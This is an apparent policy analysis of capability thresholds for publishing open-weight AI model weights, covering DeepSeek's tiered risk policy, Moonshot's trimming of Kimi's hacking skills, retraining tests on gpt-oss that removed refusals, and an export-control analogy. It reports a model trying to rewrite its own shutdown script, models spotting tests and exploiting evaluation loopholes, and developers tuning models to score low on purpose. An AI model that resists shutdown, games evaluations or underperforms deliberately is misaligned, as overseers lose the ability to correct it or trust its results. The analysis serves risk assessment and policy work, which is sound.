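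Loss of control is the risk that a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. Developers mostly test for abilities that could contribute to it, such as evading monitoring and speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to track both alongside general capability. These tests matter less for a release pledge than for a limit on training, because a model that can escape its developer's control is dangerous even before its weights are published. They still have some use for release pledges, since people who run published weights may monitor the model less carefully than its developer would.

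A pledge that turns these results into a threshold has to specify whom the model would help. OpenAI's safety policy, for example, rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. Zhang found that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes describing each imagined attacker by six attributes, including money, time and prior knowledge. Two laboratories that assumed different attackers could both test the same model correctly and still disagree about whether a member may publish it.

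### Testing the model an attacker would have

Published weights come without the provider's filters and account bans, so evaluators have to test the model without these safeguards, as DeepSeek's December policy also proposed. They should also retrain the model, because some people who download it will retrain it too.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI considered whether a hostile user could fine-tune the model until it reached "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cyberattack, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

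*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines what an attacker could do by retraining gpt-oss. The assumed attacker has technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% while preserving its general abilities. On a set of questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. A pledge that relied only on tests of the released version would therefore have recorded no ability on these questions.

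They then trained the model to be good at biology, using a web browser, expert-made datasets and laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors. The trained model did one point better than o3, OpenAI's strong closed model of the time, on one of the company's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. It still fell short of experts at debugging procedures.

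The cyber training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on a harder, professional set held out from training. Its gains were within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. On five simulated networks, no model solved anything without hints. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They attributed the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and tool use, which extra hacking practice did not fix.

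OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability, and the company released it. In their tests, Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably overstated how much it added to what open models could already do. They used fairly simple tools, and some results had error margins several points wide. They also warned that small advances over a series of releases could together bring open models to a dangerous level of capability.

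In October 2026, Meta relied on safety training and an internal risk check for Muse Spark Open, while Moonshot tried to remove one dangerous ability during training.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's launch post on Kimi, its product site, describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. The extra training made the model better at both programming and hacking. It scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the improvement in hacking to security material in its general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It wanted to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*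 (2026).

The case is informative because Moonshot also trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the share of exploit tasks each version solved.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
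| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

A model can therefore be near the top overall but deliberately weaker in one domain, and a threshold on overall capability would not account for that weakness. But the domains were only partly separate. The uncut version gained 57.2 points over K3, and the released version, with the hacking material removed, gained 47.7, about five-sixths as much. Most of the improvement seems to have come from getting better at programming in general. A perplexity threshold would probably have missed the whole jump, because K3 and K3.1 Pro share a pretrained base.

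More attempts may close much of the gap. Each model had three attempts per task. If attempts were independent and tasks equally hard, a score of 90.5% would mean a success rate of 54% per attempt, and 81% would mean 42%. At 42%, five attempts are enough to pass 90.5%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the released model would fail some of them regardless of the number of attempts, so the number needed is higher. An attacker working on a private copy of the target software can retry many times.

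Further training is the other way to restore the ability, and the evidence on it is mixed. The uncut version shows that the right data can bring this model to 90.5%, and hacking competitions publish suitable puzzles, such as those OpenAI used. Retraining a model with nearly three trillion parameters is expensive, though a state could perhaps afford it. The failure to improve gpt-oss is only weak evidence that retraining K3.1 Pro would fail, because nobody had removed hacking material from gpt-oss, and its main problem was general clumsiness, which is much less of a problem in K3.1 Pro.

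Removing material before pretraining might have a longer-lasting effect. O'Brien and colleagues argued in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering pretraining data can build safeguards that resist tampering. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in pretraining gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Moonshot's cuts came after K3's pretraining, so whatever K3 had already learned about hacking was still in the weights.

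A pledge with a cyber threshold should have the evaluator retrain the trimmed model on security tasks and compare its new score with the threshold. If a few thousand dollars of training restores the missing points, the trimming should not count as a safeguard. If restoring them takes millions, the trimming keeps the ability from most criminals, which may be enough for a threshold meant to prevent ordinary misuse.

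### Error near the threshold

Test results have error margins, which matter most to a pledge when a model scores near the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the threshold were 156, Google could cite the score to argue that the model falls below it, but an opponent could object that the interval extends above it.

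The pledge has to specify in advance whether only a model's score or the whole interval around it must be below the threshold. If only the score must be, roughly half of the models exactly at the threshold will get through by luck. Requiring the whole interval to be below it lets fewer dangerous models through, but a model that has taken few tests will have a wide interval, so its developer may have to withhold it even if it is harmless. The stricter rule is better because releasing weights is permanent, and it also gives developers a reason to submit to more testing. A trailing developer like Nvidia would lose little, since its models are well below any likely threshold.

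Chance also helps a developer that tests repeatedly. Suppose a pledge allows publication if a model solves at most 50 of 100 dangerous tasks, and the model's true success rate is 55%. The model will pass about 18% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the model will pass 64% of the time, even though the reported score is accurate. Pooling all five runs would cut that chance to between 1% and 2%. The pledge should require members to report every run or have someone else count the results.

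Some errors in capability tests do not shrink with more runs. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang also reports that even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

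This makes the burden of proof an important drafting choice. If a pledge allows release unless a test finds danger, it will let through models whose abilities the tests missed. Requiring tests to rule out danger before release may amount to a ban near the frontier, where ruling it out is getting harder. Weaker models are easier to clear, since a model that cannot finish the easy steps will not manage the hard ones. The stricter rule therefore mainly restricts the strongest developers, as a tiered pledge is supposed to do.

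### Who runs the tests, and who wants a low score

Developers usually want high scores and tune their models to get them. A pledge reverses this incentive, because a low score allows a member to publish its model. A member could test with little thinking time, few attempts or poor tools, or leave the model's refusals in place, and still report its scores accurately. It could even train the model to fail the tasks in the test.

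Developers have a harder time underreporting a model's overall capability than its dangerous abilities, because customers want to see good results on the same benchmarks the pledge uses. Moonshot could hardly advertise a near-tie with Claude Opus 5.5 at coding and tell a pledge's evaluator that its model was mediocre. But customers don't choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens, so a developer can report a low score there without losing sales. Outside testing is therefore most needed for dangerous abilities, where it is also most expensive.

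OpenAI's perplexity proposal had the same weakness. According to The Rupture Brief, each laboratory would measure loss on its own private code, so the scales cannot be compared, and neither of OpenAI's essays provides for an outside verifier. Kaplan suggested placing evaluators inside the laboratories. Under a release pledge, these evaluators could see unfiltered checkpoints such as the one Moonshot kept. Nobody outside the company can repeat Moonshot's comparison without that checkpoint.

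An evaluator testing a model before release needs either the weights or a place to retrain the model without taking the weights away. Chinese developers may be reluctant to give either kind of access to a government body such as CAISI or AISI, and American developers would feel the same about a Chinese one. A private evaluator that both accept would still need specialists, computing time and secret test questions. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars, which a small company cannot spend on every release. The pledge could require full retraining only for models that come close to the threshold on cheaper tests, and a common fund could pay for it.

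After publication, anyone can download, retrain and retest an open-weight model, a check that closed models do not allow. A member that understated its model's abilities therefore risks exposure within weeks. The finding would come too late to keep the weights private, but it could still count as a breach, which would matter to a member that had put down a deposit or wanted to publish its next model.

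## Thresholds set by comparison with released models

Evaluators can use these tests without fixing a pass mark in advance by giving them to both a member's new model and the strongest models that anyone can already download. The comparison determines whether the member may publish the new model. This relative threshold restricts trailing developers little, because their models would be compared with stronger ones.

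### Marginal and cumulative risk

The argument for comparing a model with those already released is that a criminal who can already download a strong model gains little from a weaker one. On this view, the relevant risk is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models and tools already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework based on this idea. Under this framework, analysts compare what people can do with an open model with what they could already do using existing technology, such as search engines, and allow for the defences already in place. The paper's review of earlier misuse studies found too little research to show how much risk open models added.

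Let P be the capability of the best open model, and let H(x) be the harm people would do in a year if the best open model had capability x. A release with capability c then adds

marginal risk = H(max(P, c)) − H(P)

This is zero whenever c is no higher than P. Cumulative risk is the total added by a series of releases, H(P_n) − H(P_0), where P_0 is the level at the start and P_n the level after n releases. Suppose developers approve any release that adds at most 2 units of yearly harm, and each of the next ten adds 1.5. They will approve all ten, and yearly harm will rise by 15 units. A limit of 10 units on the total would have stopped the seventh release.

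OpenAI applied marginal-risk reasoning to gpt-oss, concluding after retraining tests that the model posed no greater danger than other existing models, open or closed. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel grant in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this may seem sensible, but object that the baseline is "a moving target" and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. If they had presented such evaluations, they could have included gpt-oss in the baseline.

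A relative threshold for open weights should compare new releases with models that people can already download. Including closed models in the baseline makes a release look safer than it is. An open model that only matches a closed one still adds risk, because its weights come without a provider's monitoring and bans.

A release no stronger than existing open models can also add risk if it is cheaper to run. At the prices AISI reported for its simulated network attack, $1,000 buys about 22 attempts with GLM-5.2 and about 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the cheaper model could be more useful to an attacker even if it fails more often. A small model that runs on a laptop can add risk in a similar way, because its users don't have to rent servers from a company that might notice them. Evaluators could account for much of this by comparing what each model achieves on the same budget.

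### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek has published the most detailed relative threshold of any developer. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy, which begins by reaffirming its commitment to open weights. DeepSeek distributes models as downloadable weights and as a service through its website and API. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), each channel needs its own approval, so a model approved for the service does not automatically qualify for release as open weights.

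The policy covers four risk domains. The cyber domain concerns large-scale attacks. The chemical and biological domain concerns whether a model makes weapons easier to design, obtain or use. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large groups of people, or people who make important decisions. Loss of control includes a model copying or improving itself without permission.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek rates a model separately in each domain instead of using its overall benchmark ranking. A model that trails the leaders on average could still be the best at finding software flaws. In each domain, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled channels such as an API.

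| Level | Position in a risk domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the open-weight reference, below the frontier reference | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and explicit approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference | No publication unless red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin. The committee must also approve |

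A red line here is an absolute level of danger that DeepSeek will not accept, whatever other developers have released. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. At L2, it prioritises mitigations that keep working after publication, according to 智东西, a Chinese technology site. That rules out relying on server-side filters and favours changes to the model itself, such as careful selection of training data.

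Rating each domain separately leaves a small gap. If one open model scores 80 in cyberattacks and 50 in biology, and another scores 50 and 80, a new model that scores 79 in both would be L1 in each domain, even though no open model had combined the two abilities. This hardly matters for most crimes, because an attacker can switch between models. It could matter for a long task that a single agent carries out, especially in the loss-of-control domain, where the danger comes from several abilities working together.

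DeepSeek's evaluators look at a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. 刘, for example, distinguishes a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that does deceive them. This distinction is useful when a provider controls the model, but a lack of harmful inclinations is much weaker protection once the weights are published, because anyone can retrain them.

The tests without guardrails, which 观察者网 reports cover all four domains, are the strongest part of the policy because guardrails can change the results a great deal. DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to evaluate one of its V4-Pro models, and Concordia published its findings on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that in Concordia's tests a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Evaluators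 set up such situations deliberately, so the figures do not predict how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But a developer that tested only the service with guardrails would have underestimated how often the downloaded model did this by a factor of more than three.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how the tiers could work. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's exploit tasks. If that model were the open-weight reference, the version of Kimi with the hacking material, at 90.5%, would be at least L2, while the version Moonshot released without it, at 81%, would be L1. Removing the material would therefore have let Moonshot skip the red-line analysis and the committee, even though the released model solved almost two and a half times as many of the tasks as its predecessor.

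### What the policy leaves open

ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, so much depends on what the company accepts as a safety margin. If it puts the remaining risk at 7 on a scale where the red line is 10, the margin is 3. If that estimate could be too low by 4, the model may already be past the red line. DeepSeek's staff have to record their uncertainty, but without a rule for how large the margin must be relative to that uncertainty, two careful committees could decide the same case differently.

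DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the full analysis behind a margin either. It plans to issue a model card with each release, summarising the evaluations, including external ones, and the reasons for publishing. Outsiders would therefore learn roughly why DeepSeek considered an L3 model safe enough, but could not check how close the model came to the limit. To reproduce the rating, they would also need to know which reference models DeepSeek used, since leaving out one strong open model could turn an L1 release into an L2.

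No outside body enforces the policy, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes as internal. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that release them. These arrangements are sensible, but everyone with a vote appears to work for the company, and some have an obvious interest in a launch. 刘 doubts that companies will keep self-imposed commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

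It is also unclear whether the policy is still in force. 观察者网, which noticed the document's removal on 4 December, reported no reason for it and worked from copies that social media users had saved. On 5 December ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current and did not mention the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting the text, reconsidering the policy, or following it privately. Until the company explains the removal, the policy is better evidence of how a relative threshold can be written than of what DeepSeek will do with its next model.

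### A reported cap on American open models

In mid-2026 the Washington Post reported that US officials had considered a cruder design, capping American open models at the level of Chinese ones. On marginal reasoning, the cap is attractive because publishing an American model no better than Moonshot's would give Chinese companies or foreign hackers little they didn't already have. American developers could also still compete for users who want open weights.

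Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) partly supports the idea that such discussions were under way. A senior White House official indicated on 14 July that further executive action on open models was possible, and the American developer Reflection AI was among the companies that had recently proposed a framework for them. The report does not mention a cap. According to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), people familiar with the White House's August framework, which exempts open models, said that an open model might still face review later if it achieved a breakthrough in capability. That would also be a kind of relative threshold, though a vague one, because nobody has published what counts as a breakthrough.

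A cap would probably have restricted few American releases in 2026. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that in October, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's 501-billion-parameter Beam both scored below the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. The companies reported these scores themselves and had no reason to understate them. The case of Amazon's Ergo, published in December, is less clear. In Amazon's comparison, it trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro except on very long tasks, so a cap based only on those tasks would have stopped it.

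The cap would also have moved within weeks. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. In Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, a speaker explained that the model surprised Washington because it showed a smaller gap between the United States and China than many had expected. An American limit tied to Chinese models would have risen on the day of Moonshot's release, without any American official deciding to raise it. A foreign competitor would control this drift. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of highly capable systems, and any of them could raise the cap.

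A cap on American models that is set by comparison with Chinese models does not restrict the Chinese ones. Axios reported that the administration had considered other measures for those, including letting US companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. If officials had used such measures to keep Chinese models out of the American market, they would still have had to decide whether models that Americans could not easily use should count when setting the cap. Such models should count if the aim is to prevent misuse, because a criminal can download them anyway.

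### The AI Diffusion rule

The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion rule, an export rule from January 2025, included a relative threshold. It would have required licences for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the strongest open one. Requiring a licence for a weaker closed model would serve little purpose if the foreign buyer could download a better model for free.

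DeepSeek's policy uses the strongest open model to identify which models need extra checks before publication, whereas the Diffusion rule used it to exempt closed models from export controls. Both follow marginal reasoning, and both loosen as open models improve. Under the Diffusion rule, a company like Meta or DeepSeek could have narrowed American export controls by publishing the weights of a stronger model, which would have freed more closed models for export. The government rescinded the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody observed this effect.

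A rule of this kind also needs a definition of "less powerful". A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might score 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores almost five points more with about a twentieth of the compute. Its release would free the closed model for export if power means the score, but the closed model would still need a licence if power means training compute. The score is the better measure here because foreign buyers care about how well a model works, not how much compute went into it.

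The same exemption appears in rules about protecting weights from theft. METR (2025) hosts a developer's safety framework that requires strong protection for unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models contains a similar exemption. A thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one that is free, so the exemption saves small companies money with little loss of safety. If the pledge's members adopted it, though, the duty to guard a withheld model would end as soon as somebody released a more capable open-weight model.

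### The ratchet

A relative threshold that follows the strongest open model can go up but not down, because nobody can recall published weights. After each release the open reference becomes

R_new = max(R_old, c)

where c is the capability of the model just published. Suppose the best open model scores 80 and the frontier model 100, and DeepSeek and a rival both use DeepSeek's tiers.

| Release | Level | Open reference afterwards |
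|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek publishes a model that scores 78 | L1 | 80 |
| DeepSeek publishes a model that scores 86 | L2 | 86 |
| The rival publishes a model that scores 85 | L1 | 86 |
| An uncommitted developer publishes a model that scores 93 | no rule applies | 93 |
| DeepSeek publishes a model that scores 92 | L1 | 93 |

The L1 release doesn't affect other developers. The L2 release raises the reference to 86, so the rival can publish its model scoring 85 after an ordinary evaluation. The day before, it would have needed a red-line analysis and committee approval. Only DeepSeek went through those checks, but everybody benefited from the higher reference. After the uncommitted developer's release, DeepSeek can publish a model scoring 92 with fewer checks than it needed for the one scoring 86.

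Supporters of relative thresholds can fairly defend the last row, because withholding a model that scores 92 protects almost nobody once anyone can download one that scores 93. The problem is the second row, where DeepSeek itself raised the level that the public could reach. A strict relative threshold, which would let members match the reference but never exceed it, would forbid that release, so only uncommitted developers could raise the reference. It would also restrict the strongest open-weight developers most. DeepSeek's L2 is a compromise that lets the company exceed the reference if its committee agrees.

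Small steps make the compromise harder to defend. If each L2 release scores 4 points above the last, five releases raise the open reference from 80 to the old frontier of 100. The committee might find each advance acceptable compared with the previous model, even if nobody would have approved a single release that went from 80 to 100.

The frontier reference moves too. If open models trail by 20 points and the lag is four months, the frontier is rising by about 5 points a month. A model that matches today's frontier score of 100 is L3. Next month the frontier is at 105, so the same model is L2. After four months the best open model also reaches 100, and soon afterwards the model is L1. On these assumptions, the strictest tier delays a release by weeks, and all the tiers together delay it by about four months. That gives defenders some time to prepare, but no capability stays restricted permanently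 if somebody keeps raising the reference.

Measurement error can also raise the threshold repeatedly, even when no developer makes progress. Suppose ten developers publish models that all have a true ability of 80, and the tests have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 83 on average. If the pledge uses the highest score as its reference, members may publish models that are 3 points better than anything available. Some of those models may also score too high by chance, which would raise the threshold again. Evaluators can prevent most of this by testing the reference model several times, on the same day and with the same tools as the candidate, and using its average score.

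Unequal testing effort would distort the comparison further. OpenAI erred on the side of caution with gpt-oss by retraining only the new model. A developer that wanted to publish could do the opposite by working hard to get the best out of the released model and barely trying with its own. A pledge would therefore have to require the same effort on both.

Developers do not always raise the reference level when they can. Moonshot cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, and Alibaba and Tencent have announced steps to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, 观察者网 reports. These choices are voluntary, and all three companies could reverse them in their next releases.

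### Absolute red lines

A threshold set by comparison with released models can rise with each new release. The obvious way to stop this is to add a limit that does not depend on other models. DeepSeek's red-line analysis draws on version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory published together. According to 观察者网, DeepSeek uses five red lines across its four domains. Each red line is defined by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible.

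The three dimensions matter for open weights because the same model can be acceptable in one environment and not in another. A model that could help a moderately skilled criminal attack a power company may stay below the red line if it is offered as a monitored service whose provider bans suspicious users. Once its weights are published, anyone can run it on any machine, so the developer has to assume the worst about both the environment and the source of the threat. Only the limits of the model's abilities can then keep it below the line.

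Shanghai AI Laboratory has applied earlier versions of the framework to models. Its first technical report, from July 2025, paired red lines with lower "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It found that none of the recent models it tested had crossed a red line, though some had crossed yellow ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February as models' general abilities grew. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the early results are weak evidence of where the strongest models of December 2026 stand relative to these lines.

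In the example above, a red line at 90 would have allowed DeepSeek's 86 and blocked its 92. But the uncommitted developer had already published a 93 by then, and red lines are hardest to defend in that situation. By marginal reasoning, blocking the 92 would lose DeepSeek users and protect hardly anyone. A red line is therefore most useful before any developer has crossed it, because it keeps members from crossing it first. Once someone else has crossed it, the remaining benefits are smaller. Members do not supply a cheaper or more convenient version of the dangerous model, and they have no reason to welcome an outsider's release because they do not gain from it.

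DeepSeek's policy requires red-line analysis only at L2 and L3. If an uncommitted developer publishes a model beyond a red line, any slightly weaker DeepSeek model becomes L1, and DeepSeek can publish it after an ordinary evaluation even if it is also past the red line. DeepSeek can still refuse a release if that evaluation finds the risk unacceptable, but the analysis designed to check for this danger would no longer be required just when open models had become most dangerous. Requiring red-line analysis for every model near a red line, whatever its level, would fix this. A member might then have to withhold a model that adds little to the existing danger, and the pledge's drafters should decide in advance whether to accept that.

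### Keeping a record of cumulative risk

As a second safeguard against small steps, DeepSeek has its staff estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and what the release contributes. 智东西 reports that they must record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution. A committee that looks at the cumulative figure can see that five advances of 4 points add up to 20, the kind of build-up Wallace and colleagues warned about.

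The record helps only if its baseline stays fixed. If staff reset the baseline to the current best open model before each release, the cumulative contribution always equals the marginal one. If a pledge instead fixes the baseline at 80 and allows a total rise of 10 points, releases at 84 and 88 would pass, with cumulative rises of 4 and 8, and one at 92 would fail, with a rise of 12. Under a marginal test, each of the three would count as a 4-point rise.

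It also matters whose releases the record includes. Suppose seven developers each keep their own record, with a limit of 10 points on their own contributions, and take turns publishing a model 4 points better than the last. Each stays well inside its limit, but together they raise the open reference from 80 to 108, past the old frontier. A company that counts only its own releases would miss nearly all of the rise, and one that counts everyone's could find that its rivals had used up the whole allowance. With a shared record, every member would know how much of the allowance was left, but each would have a reason to publish quickly before others used it.

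A capability score is also a poor measure of harm. Going from 88 to 92 may add far more harm than going from 80 to 84 if that is the step that lets a model complete an attack without expert help. Staff who record harm directly have to estimate how many more attacks would succeed and how bad they would be, which is much harder than reading a score and gives them more room to choose a convenient answer. DeepSeek has set no numerical limit on the cumulative contribution, so its committee could record a rising total for years without having to refuse a release.

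## Where a threshold can be placed

A red line or a limit on cumulative risk stops a relative threshold from rising forever, but somebody still has to choose the level. P, the capability of the best open model, sets the lower bound. If members promise not to publish anything above a threshold θ that is below P, they withhold models weaker than one that anybody can download. The upper bound is U, the lowest capability at which a model makes some serious harm feasible. If θ is at or above U, a member can publish a dangerous model without breaking the pledge. A useful threshold therefore satisfies

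P ≤ θ < U

and none exists once P has reached U. If P rises by g points a year, members have (U − P)/g years left to agree. With P at 150, U at 160 and a gain of ten points a year, that is one year.

The earlier example of five developers put the threshold at 85. If developer A has already published its model, which scores 100, a threshold of 85 protects almost nobody, and the lowest useful one is 100. At that threshold, none of the five would give up anything this year, so joining the pledge would require less of them than the example suggested. The pledge would restrict only models that score above 100, which A will probably train first and D much later.

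Members can measure P by testing published models. U is much harder to find, because it depends on the harm, the user and what else the user has.

### Export controls on computers

American officials faced the same problem with computers. By the early 1990s, the United States required a licence to export any computer above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rule was meant to keep potential adversaries from using fast computers to design nuclear weapons or break codes, but such computers were becoming ordinary products. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the departments of Commerce and Defense, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) worked out where the limit could be set.

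They argued that the policy made sense only if some important military problems needed fast computers, some hostile countries could work on those problems, and fast computers had features that let a government control who received them.

Goodman and colleagues set their lower bound at the performance of the fastest machine whose spread nobody could control. A government could not track personal computers, because dozens of vendors sold them by the million, but it could track a few dozen supercomputers that cost more than $10 million each. They assumed that a mass-produced machine became uncontrollable two years after it went on sale, which gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

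The upper bound came from asking people who did military computing what the smallest adequate machine was for each job. These minimums fall over time as algorithms improve. About two-thirds of the weapons research programmes examined could already manage to some degree with networks of computers that export controls could not restrict, and a country designing its first nuclear weapon did not need a supercomputer. Among the jobs still out of reach, one cluster needed around 7,000 MTOPS, including radar and submarine-detection work, and another needed 10,000 MTOPS or more, including military weather forecasting.

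This left a range of roughly 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS. A cautious government could choose the bottom of the range, to control every computer it could. A government could also set the limit just below the power needed for the least demanding job still out of reach, which would allow more sales with little loss of security. To weigh sales against security explicitly, it could look for a level with many computers just below it and many sensitive jobs just above. Goodman and colleagues found that a limit of 7,000 would give up protection for very few of the jobs that a limit of 4,000 would cover. They expected the level below which computers could not be controlled to reach about 7,600 in 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000, so they urged the government to review the limit at least once a year.

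McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, recorded what the government did.

| Announced | Licence limit (MTOPS) | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Computers generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Computers generally |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The same |
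| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The government raised the limit seven times, to 974 times its original level, which meant it doubled about once a year. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of the chips would have reached 190,000 MTOPS. By 2004, new office desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

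The requirements of the dangerous jobs were falling while the limit rose, so with each increase the government conceded that more of these jobs were within everyone's reach. Goodman and colleagues thought that controls could still be useful if new sensitive jobs with the highest requirements kept appearing. If none did, the government could only choose how soon to give up controlling the old ones.

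According to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, the Stanford study had no empirical evidence that computers at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and officials raised the limits without analysing the threat. The report also found that countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers without restrictions. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when the study they relied on put the uncontrollable level at twice that.

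Pledge members could make the same mistake. A newly published model is easy to notice, but evidence about U is slow and expensive to collect. If members review the threshold without new evidence about U, they will tend to raise it whenever P rises. They should therefore have to say, each time they raise it, which harms they now consider feasible for anyone with an open model.

Weights are harder to control than computers in one respect, because they become uncontrollable on the day of release. Computers took a year or two, and governments could sometimes get one back. In 1997 the United States recovered a Sun computer that had reached a Chinese weapons institute without a licence. But the mass market for personal computers raised the uncontrollable level of computer performance regardless of what governments wanted, while P rises only when a developer publishes a stronger model. If every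 capable developer joined the pledge and kept to a fixed threshold, P could not rise above it.

When the Stanford researchers wrote about the subject again in 1998, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, buyers could add processors to a computer without the vendor knowing. GAO reports that the researchers thought this problem could be addressed by a proposal to judge each computer by the highest performance it could reach after upgrades. Retraining a model before comparing it with a threshold follows the same principle.

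### Who finds a substitute first

A single value of P assumes that everyone has access to the same models. Commey (2026) models unequal access in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A government agency or a rich criminal group may steal weights, distil a paid service or buy access through intermediaries, while a hospital's security team probably won't. Commey assumes that if a developer withholds a model, group i finds an adequate substitute after a random delay, at a constant rate of λ_i per year. The average wait is 1/λ_i years, and the chance of having a substitute by year t is 1 − e^(−λ_i t). If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add.

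Releasing the model gives everybody access at once. What it adds for group i at year t is therefore the chance that the group would still have been without a substitute, multiplied by q_i, the usefulness of the model to that group:

added capability = q_i × e^(−λ_i t)

Commey's baseline sets the rate at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, 0.70 for defenders, and near zero for opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get. With q = 1 for everyone, the results after one year are as follows.

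| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one within a year | What release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | very long | near 0% | nearly 1 |

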